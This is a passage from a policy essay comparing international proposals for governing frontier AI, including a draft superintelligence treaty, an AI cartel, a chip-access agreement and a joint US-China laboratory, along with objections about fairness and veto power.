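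The treaty also depends on slowing diffusion, so it would ban some AI research, including teaching and publishing it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that laboratories would have to protect their algorithms and data, so that outsiders would have only what the open-source community knows. The nearest precedent is the American rule that information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists. Models already released cannot be recalled. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's limit, many of them open-weight. The drafters hope only to prevent large modifications to these models.

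Even a well-enforced halt could become easier to break over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less time each year to build AI more advanced than the pause allows. Suppose that at the start of the pause, a government's hidden chips would need four years to complete a forbidden training run. If the government's stock doubles every year and it always hides the same share, the run would take only six weeks by 2040. The draft treaty would let the council cap chip production to limit this danger.

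### Keeping military AI recognisable

Jane Vaynman, who with Coe developed the theory of nuclear collusion, has since applied it to AI in a chapter with the political scientist Tristan Volpe. The chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look so alike. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to algorithms, data and plans for their use, and no government would give a rival that much access.

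Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose keeping AI's military uses recognisable rather than trying to limit AI itself. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that required military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on distinct hardware or stay on separate networks. Members would follow one set of rules and impose stricter ones on outsiders. A state that wanted advanced military AI or a security guarantee from a member would have to adopt the cartel's standards.

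Companies would need a reason to join. Vaynman and Volpe expect them to want military contracts and to fear exclusion from markets. They cite the American chemical industry, which could have lost $600 million a year if it had stayed outside the treaty banning chemical weapons.

The shared interest here is in seeing a rival's military build-up, which differs from the interest behind the NPT. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the leading states are roughly equal, and say that cheating must bring only a small and short-lived advantage. In another chapter, the political scientist James Fearon gives this assumption some support, arguing that even very advanced AI would not let one nuclear power safely disarm another. If he is right, each can more safely accept the other's AI. But in the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, so a mistaken fear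 could still lead to an attack.

Vaynman and Volpe consider an NPT-style duopoly insufficient because too many states have significant AI capabilities and companies matter as much as governments. The point about companies is stronger, since the United States and China are far ahead of other states in models and computing power. They also say that AI lacks chokepoints, which is true of models but not of chips. The cartel's own weakness is that a watermark identifies only the systems that carry one. An army could run an unmarked civilian model on ordinary servers, and proving it would require the intrusive inspection that the proposal is meant to avoid.

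### Chips for certified states

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would build on existing control by linking access to the latest AI chips to membership of an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA. A country could import these chips in large numbers only if it regulated its frontier developers to the agency's standards, but a country that failed could apply again.

Only the United States and the four other chip-producing governments would need to participate actively in the agreement. They would first set up a registry of chips, which could begin with reports from six companies, and then trace who was responsible for each chip. Belfield thinks producers would support this to avoid creating "compute havens", which would attract reckless developers as tax havens attract money. Denying a country chips could work quickly, since chips go out of date within years and a country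 cannot reach the frontier by stockpiling them.

China would be outside the agreement at first. Belfield sees little chance of including it, given the rivalry, its objections to export controls and American fears of espionage. But he says the agreement would let China join later, because it could regain access to chips if inspectors verified that it met the standards. In the meantime, allied control would replace the great powers' shared interest and their acceptance of each other's possession, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on the bloc's discipline and its control over the key technology.

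That was easier to assume in 2024, when Belfield wrote that an independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. Huawei is now courting foreign governments, and any country the agreement refused would be a potential customer. The London suppliers' group avoided this problem by including the Soviet Union from the start. The allies could still reach an agreement first, but they would have to offer China good terms before Huawei had enough chips to make the offer unattractive.

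### A shared laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries share the best AI model so that they don't fight over who has it. They reject disarmament because AI would also cure diseases and create wealth, so giving it up would mean losing far more than a weapon. Because a model is so easy to copy, the leading country could let its rival catch up at once, but neither government would trust the other to share its best work.

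One proposal is to merge a leading laboratory from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the merged laboratory more talent and money than any competitor. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

The plan's split would require a large concession from the United States. According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, the United States had about five times China's capacity in large AI clusters. If running models took the same share of capacity in both countries, the United States would have to hand over 40 per cent of its capacity for running models, or wait for China to expand its own fivefold. Both sides would also still need to be able to detect secret laboratories, because the arrangement fails if either side has a better one.

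Goldstein and Salib do not discuss countries other than the US and China. A joint laboratory might make collusion easier, since each power would lose if the other leaked their shared model. But each would also have its own version to offer to friendly countries, and the two could keep competing for foreign customers.

### Who is denied what

| Proposal | Who is denied what | Who enforces | What excluded states receive |
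|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | All states: a dash for superintelligence. Rogue actors: advanced chips and dangerous models | Rivals against each other; governments together against rogue actors | Nothing for pariah states |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | All states: large training runs. Non-members: chips as well | The United States and China, with a technical staff | Monitored chips and use of existing AI if they join |
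| AI cartel | Outsiders: military AI that does not meet the cartel's standards | Leading states and companies | Military technology or protection if they comply |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Uncertified states: large numbers of the latest chips | Chip-producing states, with an agency | Chips and shared benefits once certified |
| Joint laboratory | No explicit denial | The two governments, over each other | Nothing specified |

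None of these proposals would have the United States and China keep frontier AI for themselves and jointly deny it to countries such as France or India. *Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest, but its targets are terrorists and small pariah states. The draft treaty has the strongest joint enforcement, but the two powers could ask other countries to accept it only because they themselves would stop too. This suggests that even supporters of joint action by the two powers doubt that other countries would accept, or could be made to accept, an AI version of the 1968 bargain.

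### The fairness objection

India refused to sign the NPT because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Indian leaders later called the five nuclear-weapon states' right to keep their arsenals "nuclear apartheid". A middle power could say much the same of an AI duopoly, and could also object that it would be giving up a technology its whole economy might need.

The objection applies more to some proposals than to others. Belfield expects critics to call his agreement unfair and arrogant, and thinks that big chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would resent it. But any country could in principle meet his standard, whereas no country can now meet the NPT's 1967 cutoff. The draft treaty addresses India's complaint about arsenals, since the leaders would accept the same limits on training as everyone else, but not the complaint about who makes the rules.

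Unfairness also has practical effects. The Nuclear Suppliers Group barred India from sensitive technology until 2008, when it granted an exemption. Vaynman and Volpe say India earned the exemption by showing that it complied with non-proliferation norms. But India had by then tested nuclear weapons twice and still had not joined the NPT, so an excluded country could conclude instead that India was exempted because it had become too important to leave out.

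Countries that an AI regime offended would also have an alternative to turn to. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that in July 2026 the chair of the World AI Conference recorded an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing had proposed a year earlier.

### Two governments with a veto

Some people would object to a duopoly even if it treated every other country alike. Under the draft treaty, Washington and Beijing would receive training code and data from companies worldwide, help decide which research was legal, and possibly be able to switch off chips remotely. A government could use this knowledge to help its own companies or to watch its critics.

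The drafters reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company builds a superintelligence it can control, they write, between one and ten people might hold power over it. They also suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency as safeguards. This is a reasonable case for having some agreement rather than none, but it does not show that two governments should run that agreement.

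The consensus rule makes the problem worse. The council has to approve a surprise inspection unanimously, so either the United States or China could block one on its own territory or a friendly state's. The council also reviews whether a member's attack on a data centre was necessary and proportionate, and either power could veto a finding against itself. Each would run its own intelligence operation to watch the other, but smaller members would have no comparable protection against either.

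### Shared benefits and seats for chip producers

Belfield's proposed agency would, like the IAEA, both share the technology's benefits and enforce safeguards. Civilian nuclear technology was a weak incentive to join the NPT, but AI may be a stronger incentive to join an AI agreement because far more of an economy can use it. Sharing could also mean renting countries computing power, which they would lose if they broke the rules.

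It could take only a small share of the leaders' computing capacity. On the same 2025 figures, the United States and China together had about nine times as much capacity in large clusters as all other countries combined. If the two set aside a twentieth of theirs for other countries, the capacity available to those countries would increase by nearly half. This would give hospitals, universities and small companies much of what they want from AI, but it would not satisfy a government that wants its own frontier model to avoid depending on Washington or Beijing.

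Such governments would want a say in decisions, and the chip producers have the best claim to one. A regime that denies chips needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to keep refusing sales for years, at some loss to their companies. Several of them already resent controls that Washington tries to impose. As full parties, they could help decide which buyers to refuse and how to share the losses. The draft treaty allows the council to add members, possibly including states with "specific leverage over AI development".

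More seats would make decisions slower if every member kept a veto. If each member independently approved 90 per cent of justified inspections, a council of two would approve 81 per cent of them, but a council of six would approve only 53 per cent. The council could avoid this by deciding inspections by majority vote, or by giving producers a veto only over chip production and sales. Washington and Beijing would probably resist any rule that let others outvote them.

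Reserving seats for producers would also exclude countries that have nothing to withhold. The drafters compare their council to the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members, many of them elected to represent their regions. India has sat on it since the 1950s despite staying outside the NPT. A few elected seats on an AI council would give countries such as Brazil or Nigeria a voice, though not much power.

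Taiwan is the hardest case, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China would not accept it as a state. The drafters point out that Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the NPT and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. A similar arrangement could bring TSMC's factories under an AI agreement. But Taiwan would then be bound by rules it could not vote on, and Beijing could veto the rules for Taiwan's most important industry.
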